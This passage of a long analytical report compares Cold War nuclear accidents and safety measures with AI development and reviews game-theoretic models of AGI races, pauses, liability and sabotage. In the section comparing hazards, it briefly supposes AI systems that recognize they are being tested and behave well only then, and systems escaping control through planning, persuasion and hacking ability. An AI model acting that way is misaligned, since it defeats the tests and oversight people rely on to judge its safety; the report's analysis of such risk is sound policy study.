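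Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a secret report the next year. They deliberately exaggerated the danger where they lacked data, and calculated a "safety factor", the rate at which the air would lose energy divided by the rate at which fusion would produce it. Any value above 1 meant the reaction would die out. According to the report's abstract, quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, the factor falls to about 1.6 at very high temperatures. Only bombs much larger than those then planned could produce such temperatures, but Teller already wanted to build hydrogen bombs, which would release up to a thousand times as much energy. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator partly to measure the missing reaction rates. Fusion turned out to be less likely than the report had assumed.

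Accounts differ on how much risk Compton would accept. Nautilus puts his limit at three chances in a million, while Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reports odds of slightly less than one in three million, about nine times lower. Bethe told Scientific American that he had never feared ignition, although Bethe (1946) had called the public's concern "very well taken".

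Either figure holds only if the calculation behind it is correct. Suppose there was a 1 per cent chance that the physicists had made a serious mistake, and that a mistake would have meant one chance in a thousand of disaster. That would add a risk of ten in a million, more than three times the higher limit. Ord shows that such a mistake was possible. Before the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954, physicists assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing to the explosion. It contributed more than the form they relied on, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

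Rivalry raised the hazard in 1945 because fear of a German bomb drove the project, and wartime secrecy kept outside physicists from checking the calculations. But Germany had decided against a full-scale bomb programme in 1942, and it surrendered two months before the test. Deterrence could not reduce the hazard, which depended on how nitrogen behaves. Ord suggests that the Americans could have asked a second team to study the problem independently, even in wartime.

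### Weapons kept ready to fire

Most nuclear accidents had a more ordinary cause. On 24 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its eight crew. It was carrying two bombs, each more than 250 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has released two technical reports on the accident. The breakup pulled the safety pins out of one bomb. Its parachute opened and it went through its normal arming sequence, except that one switch was still set to "safe".

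The bomber was carrying its bombs over North Carolina because the United States kept some of its force in the air, so that a surprise Soviet attack could not destroy all of it on the ground. This may have deterred an attack, but Wohlstetter had warned that such precautions could cause accidents.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper on races for risky technologies, describes a similar trade-off in Europe. President Eisenhower secretly allowed American commanders there to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion without first reaching him, even though he feared "something foolish down the chain of command".

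Readiness also made false warnings dangerous. On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars within minutes and found no attack. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false, partly because he did not expect a real attack to begin with so few. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

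Neither alarm hurt anyone, but rivalry made both more dangerous. Each side feared a first strike and wanted to be able to fire before enemy missiles landed. Tension was especially high in 1983 because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people, and NATO was about to station new missiles in Europe that would shorten the warning time. Deterrence could reduce this danger as well as add to it, because a government with a secure second strike could doubt an alarm without losing its ability to retaliate.

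### Why extra safeguards sometimes failed

Engineers and officers did make nuclear weapons safer. In 1961 Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, recommended that nobody ever be alone with a weapon and that weapons require a code. Bombers were given an additional switch so that a second crew member had to confirm the decision to release a bomb. The air force stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on alert in 1968.

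The political scientist Scott Sagan doubted that such measures could ever be enough. His book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) compares two theories of dangerous organizations. According to high reliability theory, good design, training and backup safeguards can almost eliminate serious accidents. According to Perrow's theory of normal accidents, the safeguards themselves can interact in ways nobody foresaw. Sagan searched the history of American nuclear command for evidence and found many more near misses than he had expected.

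A false alarm took place during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a bear climbing the fence, mistook it for a saboteur, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm. Pilots there believed that war had begun and ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, but an officer stopped them on the runway.

A safeguard can also create a hazard. The US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it. In January 1968 the bomber crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs. Their conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium over the ice. A nuclear explosion would have destroyed the radar and looked like a Soviet attack.

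Adding safeguards may achieve less than it seems to, because a single accident can disable several at once. If three independent safeguards each fail in 1 per cent of accidents, all three fail together in one accident in a million. But if one accident in a thousand disables all three at once, they fail together in about one accident in a thousand, and a fourth safeguard of the same kind would barely help. At Goldsboro, the break-up of the aircraft defeated several safeguards in this way.

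Sagan also argued that organizations learn slowly from accidents because admitting them is embarrassing. A history by the Sandia engineer William Stevens, obtained by the National Security Archive, strongly supports this argument. When Sandia described one device as a "goofproofer", air force officers replied that they had no personnel who goofed off. In 1974 the laboratory warned that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed repair or retirement, but officials mostly delayed. The defence secretary did not stop the peacetime loading of one suspect type of missile onto alert bombers until 1990, after press reports and pressure from Congress.

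There has never been an accidental nuclear explosion, which is the best argument on the other side, but that record is consistent with a wide range of risks. Even if the chance of a disaster were 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would be about 45 per cent (0.99⁸⁰). Rendall and colleagues worry that governments have drawn too much comfort from the absence of nuclear war, and that early success in aligning AI could make them similarly complacent.

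### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and drifted over the districts downwind. They killed at least 66 of the people the Soviet armed forces were supposed to protect. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police confiscated hospital records. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

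The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons but secretly expanded its programme, partly because officials suspected the United States of cheating too. Rivalry therefore contributed both to the work and to the secrecy that made the anthrax leak harder to deal with. American deterrence was irrelevant because the leak was not an attack. The harm remained local largely because anthrax hardly ever spreads between people. The Soviet programme also worked on smallpox, which is contagious, and a similar leak of smallpox could have killed people in every country, including those with no part in the rivalry.

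### Making a rival's weapons safer

In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), the former US navy secretary Richard Danzig draws on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and computers to explain why he expects the pursuit of military superiority to increase the risk of losing control. A state that seeks superiority introduces complex new systems before it understands them, and its rivals soon copy those systems, often with lower safety standards. Deterrence, he writes, "is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents". He also sees little benefit in the usual remedy of keeping a human involved in each decision, and expects that benefit to shrink.

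The false alarms show that Danzig draws his distinction a little too sharply, because secure forces gave officers time to recognize a mistake. His advice does not depend on the distinction. He wants the armed forces to design systems that fail less harmfully, plan for accidents as seriously as for attacks, and help their opponents control their own technology.

A permissive action link prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the right code. American engineers developed it for weapons stationed abroad, where an ally's soldiers or a rogue officer might otherwise fire them. The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, and in December 1962 a senior Pentagon lawyer, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech. A Soviet officer who launched a missile without orders would have killed Americans, so good Soviet locks would make Americans safer. The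 United States could also explain the principle without revealing how to build a better bomb.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the precedent to AI and is more cautious. It warns that technical help with safety might also make Chinese AI more capable, and suggests that cooperation on risk management or incident reporting may be safer. It adds that the nuclear cooperation depended on experts who already knew one another. Such contacts are now limited even in the nuclear field. NTI (2026), a nuclear security non-profit, writes that strategic competition has derailed official exchanges between the United States and China, though their experts met near Beijing in July.

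Even a safety method that reveals nothing useful about capabilities can backfire. In the model that Stafford and colleagues analyse, two states choose between deploying a powerful but risky version of a technology and a weaker, safer one. Making the risky version somewhat safer can lead a state to deploy it when it would otherwise have held back, which raises the total risk. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the risk. That level is lower for bitter enemies, because they would have deployed the risky version anyway.

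### Shared risk as a bargaining tool

During the Cold War, governments also used the risk of an accident against each other. The economist Thomas Schelling explained the tactic in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). An American threat to destroy Soviet cities over West Berlin was hard to believe, because the Soviet Union would have destroyed American cities in return. Schelling's solution was a "threat that leaves something to chance". A state sends troops or ships into a confrontation, for example, and this might lead to war even if neither government decides to fight. He later compared the two sides to climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, where he might slip and pull them both over.

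If a state would lose *v* by giving way and *D* in a war, it should stand firm only while the chance of war is below *v*/*D*. A state that would lose 5 by giving way and 100 in a war will accept a risk of up to 5 per cent. A rival that would lose 10 by giving way and the same 100 in a war will accept up to 10 per cent, so it can win by raising the risk to 7 per cent. Fearon's auction between nuclear powers works in the same way.

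A state could try this with AI by refusing to slow down until its rival made concessions. The tactic would probably work less well than it did with nuclear weapons. Once one side gives way in a nuclear crisis, the danger usually subsides for both. A state that stops building AI is still exposed to an accident in its rival's laboratories, and it may also have given the rival a decisive strategic advantage. The threat also works only on a government that believes in the danger. Leaders in 1962 knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but many officials today doubt that anyone will lose control of a superintelligence. A racing state also usually wants the AI itself, so it may not stop for any concession.

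A state that is behind and has little to lose might get more out of such a threat, for example by demanding advanced chips in exchange for caution. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a capable laggard that badly fears losing is especially willing to cut corners on safety. Schelling's reasoning applies more directly to the sabotage that MAIM relies on. Each escalation would raise the chance of a war that neither nuclear power wanted, and the saboteur could still stop escalating.

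### How new is the danger from AI?

| Hazard | What makes it worse | How far the harm could spread | How people can check for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental nuclear explosion | More weapons on alert | A region, or further if it starts a war | Inspect and test the safety devices |
| False warning of attack | Less time to decide | Much of the world | Compare independent sensors |
| Leak of a biological weapon | A more contagious or deadly agent | From one district to the whole world | Test filters, seals and vaccines |
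| Ignition of the atmosphere | Hotter explosions | Everyone | Calculate, then measure reaction rates |
| Loss of control of AI | More capable systems | Everyone | Test systems that may recognize a test |

The first two rows cover most of the nuclear danger, and they support the view that AI is different. A bomb in a locked store is as powerful as one on a bomber, so governments could ground the bombers and add switches without losing destructive power. AI developers may not have that option. The ability to plan, persuade and find weaknesses in computers makes a system valuable, but would also make it hard to stop. A laboratory might follow every procedure, build exactly the capability it wanted and then lose control of the system because of that capability.

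*The Nuclear Seduction* adds another reason to separate the two. It argues that after the mid-1960s the arms race had little to do with the risk of nuclear war, because both superpowers had reached a plateau where more weapons gave neither a usable advantage. AI has no obvious plateau of this kind, and each advance may add to the danger.

The third and fourth rows make the distinction less sharp. The feared ignition of the atmosphere would have followed from a successful test, the estimated safety margin shrank as bombs grew, and the physicists went ahead without the measurements they needed. A biological weapon that spreads more easily is more useful to an attacker and more dangerous to its maker. The feared AI accident therefore has precedents, though none of them ended in a global catastrophe. Many lesser AI accidents also resemble the nuclear ones because they come from hurried deployment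 or careless access, which procedures can reduce. But applying those procedures everywhere may be harder for AI. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that AI differs from nuclear weapons more than it resembles them, partly because tens of firms in several countries are developing it.

The clearest difference between nuclear bombs and AI is in how people can test for danger. Observation does not affect how nitrogen behaves, and the measurements of the 1950s applied to every later bomb. An AI system, however, may behave well because it has recognized a test, and a good result for one system is weak evidence that a more capable successor is safe.

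## Whether the prospect of a shared catastrophe restrains rivals

One might expect rivals to be careful if one country's AI could destroy every country, much as the fear of nuclear war kept the superpowers from attacking each other. Game theorists test this expectation by modeling what each side gains or loses from every combination of choices, then looking for a stable combination, or Nash equilibrium. Some conclude that even an enormous shared danger would not slow a race, and others that a large enough danger could stop one. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what happens to a state that waits.

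### A nuclear strike and an AI deployment compared

The finance researcher David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, starts with a state that is considering a nuclear first strike. Let *V* be the value of disarming the rival, *I* the cost of the attack, π the chance that the attack destroys all the rival's weapons, and *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not. Holding back preserves the peace, which counts as zero. The attack pays only when π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* is above zero, which means when

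*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

Suppose an attack costs 10 and has a 50 per cent chance of success. If retaliation after a failed attack would cause damage of 100, the prize must be worth more than 120 to justify attacking. If the damage would be 1,000, the prize must be worth more than 1,020. Greater destruction therefore deters attack, and so do better-protected weapons, because they lower the chance of success.

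Tan then turns to two states that could each deploy AGI. Now *V* is the value of an AGI that stays under control, *I* the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe, and *D* the harm that each state suffers if it is not. If the winner takes everything, the two states can expect

leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*.

A state faces the same expected loss from a catastrophe whether it leads or follows, so the loss cancels out when it compares the two. Leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, however large *D* is. With the numbers above, a state would deploy if the prize was worth more than 20, but would expect to gain by deploying only if the prize was worth more than 120. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because states in it deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A worse catastrophe makes the region wider,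 and the larger catastrophe above raises its upper limit to 1,020.

The leader's expected value has the same form in both cases, but the value of waiting is zero with nuclear weapons and −(1 − π)*D* with AI. Waiting was not safe for Wohlstetter's duellists either, so Tan's contrast is really between rivalries in which waiting is safe and those in which it is not. Nuclear rivalries have at times belonged to the second group.

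### If waiting changes the risk

Tan assumes that AGI becomes safer as researchers spend more time on it. His formula for safety is π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time they spend and λ is how fast they learn. But the result depends heavily on the fact that he compares the leader and the follower at the same moment, so the follower gains no safety by letting the other side go first.

An invented example, which is not Tan's, shows how much. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if a state deploys its AI now, and *q* the chance if it waits. *S* is what it gets from a rival's safe AI. Leaving out the cost of deployment, the two choices are worth

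deploying: (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*

waiting: (1 − *q*)*S* − *qD*.

Take *V* = 100, *S* = 0, *D* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.2.

| Chance of catastrophe if the state waits | Value of deploying | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | −120 | −100 | Wait, by 20 |
| 20 per cent | −120 | −200 | Deploy, by 80 |
| 30 per cent | −120 | −300 | Deploy, by 180 |

The middle row is Tan's case. The state expects to lose 120 if it deploys and 200 if it waits, so it deploys. The state does better by waiting in the top row, where waiting halves the risk, perhaps because the rival is more careful or uses the extra time for safety research.

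In general, deploying is better when

(1 − *p*)*V* − (1 − *q*)*S* > (*p* − *q*)*D*.

The size of the catastrophe affects the choice unless *p* and *q* are exactly equal. If waiting lowers the risk even slightly, a large enough catastrophe makes waiting the better choice. With these figures, waiting is better if it cuts the risk by more than 8 percentage points when *D* is 1,000, or by more than 0.8 points when *D* is 10,000.

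The bottom row shows the opposite danger, that a government may think its rival is less careful than itself. The prospect of a catastrophe then gives it a reason to hurry, and the reason is stronger if the catastrophe would be worse. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and finds it in the arguments of several AI company leaders, including Elon Musk, who presented his company xAI as a corrective to less trustworthy competitors. Two governments can each believe they are the more careful one, and both would then speed up even though at least one of them must be wrong.

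### How much safety rivals would give up

States also choose how carefully to work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of that choice. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

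If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, even their own, they all choose a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1. More teams (*n*) and more enmity (*e*) therefore mean less safety. A larger μ means more safety, because capability then matters more than cutting corners. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to three races in which μ is 2.

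| Chance of disaster | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 per cent | 19 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0 per cent | 33 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |

In the model, knowledge can be harmful because a team that learns it is weak takes less care over safety to stay in the race, as does a leader that learns a rival is close. The model cannot show whether the prospect of a worse disaster would make teams more careful. Every disaster has a payoff of 0, the same as losing to a bitter rival, so no disaster can be worse than losing to such a rival.

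In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If one of two states is ahead by *d* in capability minus safety, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a small lead brings victory. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, a 73 per cent chance if *m* is 10, and more than 99 per cent if *m* is 50. States give up more safety as *m* rises, because a small gain in speed then buys a larger chance of victory.

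Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. When rivals can see each other's capabilities, a state that is far behind may stop competing, but two nearly level states may abandon safety to get ahead. In one set of simulations, openness was safer than secrecy when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous above that. This complicates plans to reassure rivals by publishing test results. If an intelligence recursion turned a small lead into dominance, the race would be highly decisive, and governments that learned they were nearly level might take more risks. Tan similarly expects inspections to calm a race while the rival is years from AGI, but thinks a state that learns its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

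Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects with historical cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented some of this build-up. But when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, accurate news of its progress led the Americans to speed up their own satellite programme. Both cases show governments hurrying, but they are not good evidence of how much safety those governments gave up, and a few chosen cases cannot test the model.

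A close race is the most dangerous kind in some models, but not all. Stafford and colleagues find that between bitter enemies, the shared risk can fall when a capable laggard catches up, because the laggard no longer has to gamble to have a chance of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' results differ most from Tan's when the harm from a disaster varies. As the harm increases, expected safety in their model stays the same or increases. Tan's states can only lead or follow, and the risk is the same either way. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state can lower the risk by being careful, though this reduces its chance of winning, so the size of the disaster affects its decision. If the losing state also runs dangerous tests, each state's own caution protects it less, and both invest less in safety.

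### Choosing before the race or during it

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask when two countries would hold back from the start. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one without knowing what the other will do. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* because of the added danger.

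Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. This is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but it brings the cost *c*. If

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and each country accelerates whatever the other does. If *c* is larger, it is a coordination game with two equilibria. Both countries may keep to the baseline, which is better for both, or both may accelerate.

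If *A* is 100, *B* is 0 and *x* is 0.2, accelerating is worth 30 before subtracting the danger, *c*. When *c* is 20, a country gets 60 by accelerating alone and 50 if both countries hold back. When *c* is 50, accelerating alone yields only 30, which is less than 50, so mutual restraint is stable. But once the rival accelerates, the country loses *c* whatever it does, so accelerating is still better by 30.

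This is Tan's cancellation in another model. The two models imply the same choice for a state whose rival is certain to race, but they differ on whether to treat the rival's racing as certain. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas he describes a race already under way, in which each side accelerates by default.

When *c* is above 30 in this example, the game is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. A country that is unsure of its rival should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than 30/*c*. This threshold is 60 per cent when *c* is 50 and 10 per cent when *c* is 300, so a country needs less trust to hold back when the shared danger is greater.

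Mutual restraint could even be stable in Tan's suicide region if both states were able to rely on it. In the invented example, a state that expects its rival to deploy compares a loss of 120 with a loss of 200. If it knows that its rival will never deploy, it compares a loss of 120 with zero. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on LessWrong, gives the general rule: if nothing happens when nobody builds, mutual restraint is stable once the chance of catastrophe exceeds

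*V*/(*V* + *D*).

For the risk of a shared catastrophe to outweigh the gain from winning, the chance of catastrophe must be above 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and above 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. This rule leaves out what a third country or a terrorist group might build while the rivals hold back.

Tan's conclusion that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged is too strong. A pause that inspectors could verify might change what each side expects the other to do, and within the suicide region this could be enough to make the pause work. His argument is stronger against a pause that nobody can check. A race under way is also evidence that the rival has chosen to race so far, although it may have done so only because it expected the other side to.

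Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with a chance *g* that AGI arrives in each one. Accelerating alone may earn a country an extra *j* per round in the meantime, for example from selling better AI products. If countries stick to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable when

*g*(*c* − (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)) > (1 − *g*)*j*.

With *c* at 50 and the other numbers as before, a 10 per cent chance of AGI per round outweighs extra earnings of up to about 2.2 a round, and a 50 per cent chance outweighs earnings of up to 20. Restraint may therefore become easier as AGI gets closer if governments believe *c* is large, but it becomes harder if they think *c* is small. Countries that can detect cheating may also sustain restraint by threatening to accelerate in response, but that threat does little to deter cheating when AGI could arrive in the next round.

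*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND's Philip Root (2026), adds sabotage to the rivals' options. In its single-round game, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, yet each one's best strategy is to sabotage the other. Decisive new weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike make the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential risks that build up over time.

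### When would a state pause?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a choice between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. They assume that a system built in a race has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and that one built under a pause has none. They base the 15 per cent figure loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W* to it, and both sides lose *C* in a catastrophe. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they let *C* be larger than anything a state could lose to its rival. The parameter σ measures technological uncertainty. When it is high, a lead or a burst of speed is a weak predictor of who will win.

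The analysis identifies four possible outcomes. In "Preemption", both states race. In "Trust", both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race. In "Safe Harmony", both pause. In "Subversion", the leading state pauses and the lagging state races to overtake it.

The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states.

| Assumptions | A mutual pause is stable if *C* is above | A state pauses even if its rival races if *C* is above |
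|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1, 15 per cent risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller advantage from winning (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 5 per cent risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |

In the first row, both states race if catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9, a state should pause whatever its rival does, which never happens in Tan's model. A pausing state still has about an 18 per cent chance of finishing ahead of a racing rival, so pausing cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 per cent to about 12. If the catastrophe is bad enough, this reduction outweighs the lower chance of winning.

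Subversion occurs only when one state is clearly ahead. Suppose the leader would win 90 per cent of the time if both states took equal care, and the other assumptions of the first row still hold. If *C* is between about 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the laggard races. This is a problem for the plan to gain a lead and use it to work on safety, because the leader's pause gives the laggard a chance to win.

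The thresholds are less reliable than they look. The 15 per cent figure sets both the risk of racing and the speed gained by racing. This explains the odd result in the last row, where making a race safer lowers the threshold at which a state would pause alone from 8.9 to 5.2, because a safer race is also a slower one. Roussel and colleagues also assume that two states which pause will still get superintelligence, and that it will be perfectly safe. Pausing would be less attractive if some danger remained afterwards, or if the losing state later built its own system.

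### Would a smaller disaster change their minds?

Tan expects little to change after a "warning shot", an AI equivalent of Chernobyl that is bad enough to frighten governments but small enough to survive. Some people hope for such a disaster, but Tan argues that it would raise governments' estimates of *D*, which cancels out, and leave the prize for winning as large as before. It might speed up the race if each government blamed the disaster on the other's standards. Tan makes an exception for a disaster severe enough to lead to new rules on liability or on sharing the benefits.

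His own formula implies that warning shots can restrain states slightly more than this. Governments may learn from an accident not only that failure is harmful but also that AI is harder to control than they thought. That would lower π and raise the threshold for deployment, *I*/π. If *I* is 10 and π falls from 50 to 10 per cent, the prize must be worth 100 instead of 20. States would hold back because they were less likely to win anything, even though the harm to everyone would still cancel out.

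Abraham and colleagues mention accidents only briefly, as a limit of their model. They suggest that hasty development could cause minor accidents and a public backlash, which might stall progress and reduce the advantage of going fast. In their notation, this would raise *x*. If *x* went from 0.2 to 0.4 in the example above, accelerating alone would be worth 10 instead of 30. That is less than a shared cost of 20, so mutual restraint would become stable. An accident that raised both governments' estimates of *c* could have the same effect. If only one government took the accident seriously, it would still have to fear being overtaken.

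### Making the winner pay or share

Tan recommends changing the payoffs in two ways. One is private liability, a penalty that falls only on the state or company that deploys unsafe AI. Because the follower doesn't pay it, it does not cancel out. If the winner still takes everything and the penalty is *K*, a state deploys when *V* is above

(*I* + (1 − π)*K*)/π.

Tan compares this with a planner who cared about both states, and who would therefore count the catastrophe twice and deploy only when the prize *V* was above (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*)/π. A state's threshold matches the planner's when the penalty *K* is 2*D*. If *I* is 10, π is 50 per cent and *D* is 100, the planner would deploy only for a prize worth more than 220, and so would a state facing a penalty of 200.

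Tan admits that nobody could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and the worst kind would leave no one alive to collect the money. He therefore wants developers to deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. But his formula assumes that developers pay the penalty only when the AI turns out to be unsafe. A penalty charged for every uncertified deployment could be smaller, at 2(1 − π)*D*, which is 100 in the example.

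A penalty of 2*D* matches the planner's decision for every possible prize, but a regulator that knew the size of the prize would need less. If the prize is 100, leading brings an expected gain of 40 after costs, so a certain penalty just above 40 would stop a state from deploying, however large *D* was. Likewise, in Abraham and colleagues' example, where accelerating is worth 30, a charge of more than 30 on any country that accelerated would make the baseline its best choice even if its rival raced. This makes liability look fairly practical for companies but much less so for states, because world dominance might be worth more than any deposit, and no authority could take one from the United States or China against its will.

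Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. Let *h* be the fraction of *V* that goes to the follower. The threshold at which leading beats following becomes *I*/((1 − 2*h*)π), which rises as *h* approaches one half. If the two sides split the prize equally, neither gains by going first. Tan calculates that states would deploy no earlier than the planner if *h* was at least

(1 − π)*D*/(*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*).

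In the example, this is about 45 per cent, and it rises to about 49.5 per cent if *D* is 1,000. The worse the catastrophe, the closer the split must be to equal. Abraham and colleagues do not propose sharing, but a higher *B* has the same effect in their model. Raising *B* from 0 to 50 cuts the value of accelerating alone from 30 to 15.

Tan proposes a treaty to share the gains, modelled on a proposed "windfall clause" under which AI developers would distribute extraordinary profits. As with other promises of restraint, a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to honour the treaty. Money might also be too little for a loser that feared domination. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager analyse a pact in which the leader shares other technical discoveries while the laggard stays out of one kind of technology, and find that it can sometimes enforce itself. The laggard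 would receive benefits throughout the pact, so it would depend less on a promise due after the race. But the leader might still develop the dangerous technology, so the pact could end the race without removing the accident risk.

### What the models leave out about governments' beliefs

None of these results measures what leaders believe. Tan notes that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, just as researchers were warning about extinction, and says this fits his model. But the two countries could also have sped up if their leaders did not believe the warnings, or expected AI to bring large benefits even without dominance. In the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a version for general readers, Tan writes that both Washington and Beijing understand that the technology is unsafe. Neither his model nor the pace of investment can confirm that assumption.

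Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, citing opinion polls, open letters, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that several governments have since founded. This is evidence of growing concern, but not of whether any leader thinks a catastrophe would be 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. The American refusal to slow down in the autumn of 2026 suggests that concern has not yet outweighed the wish to win. Leaders may also count gains that a model of national interest leaves out. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that superintelligence might save people in power from ageing and death.

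Beliefs about a rival can also affect restraint. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing to support the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

In most of the models, both sides have the same view of the danger. Suppose instead that two governments disagree about the danger in Abraham and colleagues' example, where accelerating is worth 30. One puts the shared harm at 50 and would hold back if its rival did. The other puts it at 20 and accelerates whatever its rival does. If the more worried government knows this, it accelerates too, and would do so even if it put the harm at 500. Mutual restraint becomes possible only if the less worried government's estimate rises above 30.

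## Whether states would attack, and whether sabotage would work

The mutual sabotage in Root's single-round game has little bearing on the real world unless governments are willing to attack each other's AI programmes and able to do lasting damage. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, says the AI race would cause a conflict only if leaders had a new reason to use force and deterrence then failed.

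### Why a state might attack before anyone threatens it

War destroys things that both sides want, so two hostile states can usually find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. A large shift in power can make such a bargain impossible. The weakening state may get generous terms today, but it cannot rely on them once its rival is strong enough to ignore them. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon, whose doubts about a disarming strike appeared earlier, helped develop the theory.

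An invented example shows how it works. Two states are in dispute over something worth 100 in this decade and another 100 in the next. A war costs each of them 10 and gives the winner everything from then on. The first state would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war now. It expects its chance to fall to 10 per cent in the next decade, because its rival is about to build AGI. If it attacks now, it can expect

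0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110.

Its rival could try to prevent war by giving up the whole 100 this decade. In the next decade, however, the rival would need to offer only as much as the first state could expect to gain from fighting then, which is 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0. The first state would therefore get 100 from peace and 110 from war, so it attacks despite the offer.

If the first state expected its chance of winning to fall only to 50 per cent, the rival would have to offer it 40 in the next decade. Peace would then be worth 140 to the first state. With these numbers, the first state attacks only if it expects its chance to fall below 20 per cent. The speed of the decline also matters, because two states can adjust to a slow decline with a series of small concessions.

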